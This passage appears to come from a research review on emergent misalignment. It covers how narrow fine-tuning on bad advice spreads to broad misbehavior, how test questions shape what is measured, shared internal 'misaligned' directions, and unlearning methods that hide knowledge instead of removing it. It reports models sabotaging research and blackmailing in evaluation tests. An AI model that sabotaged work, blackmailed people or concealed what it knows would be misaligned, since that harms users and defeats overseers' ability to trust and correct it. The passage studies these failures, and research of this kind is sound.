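If the general solution fits the data better, changing the size of the training steps may not be enough to avoid it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 step-size schedules on one model and one domain. None improved broad alignment without raising the loss on the narrow examples. This agrees with Turner, Soligo and colleagues' account, although such a limited test cannot rule out the existence of a schedule that would.

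How far misbehavior spreads also depends on the test questions. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that misbehavior appears more readily when the questions are structured like the training examples and when they leave more room for a coherent harmful answer. The dataset's structure and how difficult its tasks are for the model also matter. A model's misbehavior can therefore fall between narrow and general.

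That makes the choice of test questions important. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* proposes distinguishing between levels of generalization. A model trained on bad medical advice might recommend a dangerous diet, which is close to its training, suggest a reckless investment, or express a wish to rule over people, which is far from it. A model that gives bad advice on every subject and one that has adopted hostile goals could have the same average score across all three kinds of answer, but they would need different remedies.

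### Wording and internal representation

The wording of a principle does not determine how a model represents it. A model trained on the principle "be honest" may learn a habit that applies only in conversations or a standard that it also applies when using software. Kundu and colleagues mainly studied wording, since they changed the principles and measured the resulting choices. The different results for small and large models suggest that internal representation matters, but the experiment did not examine it.

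Most of Kutasov and colleagues' results likewise concern training data and behavior, but two of their observations give indirect evidence about what the model represents. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a research-sabotage test when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. And after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. These models had learned a description of Claude's values without fully applying it to themselves. Their knowledge of the constitution was still strongly correlated with better behavior in the blackmail test, so the training did more than teach them to recite it.

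Work on emergent misalignment provides more direct evidence. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice developed nearly the same internal direction, a pattern of activity that pushes answers toward misbehavior. Removing the direction found in one model reduced misbehavior in others. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this convergence, but the models started from the same pretrained network, so the result only weakly supports a claim about learners in general. Other researchers found that an internal feature associated with an "evil" character became strongly active in misaligned models.

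These results suggest that narrow training can activate a broad concept the model already has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after such training, including in emergently misaligned models. They found that the training reused functions the neurons had acquired earlier. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model can stop acting on a distinction that its network still represents.
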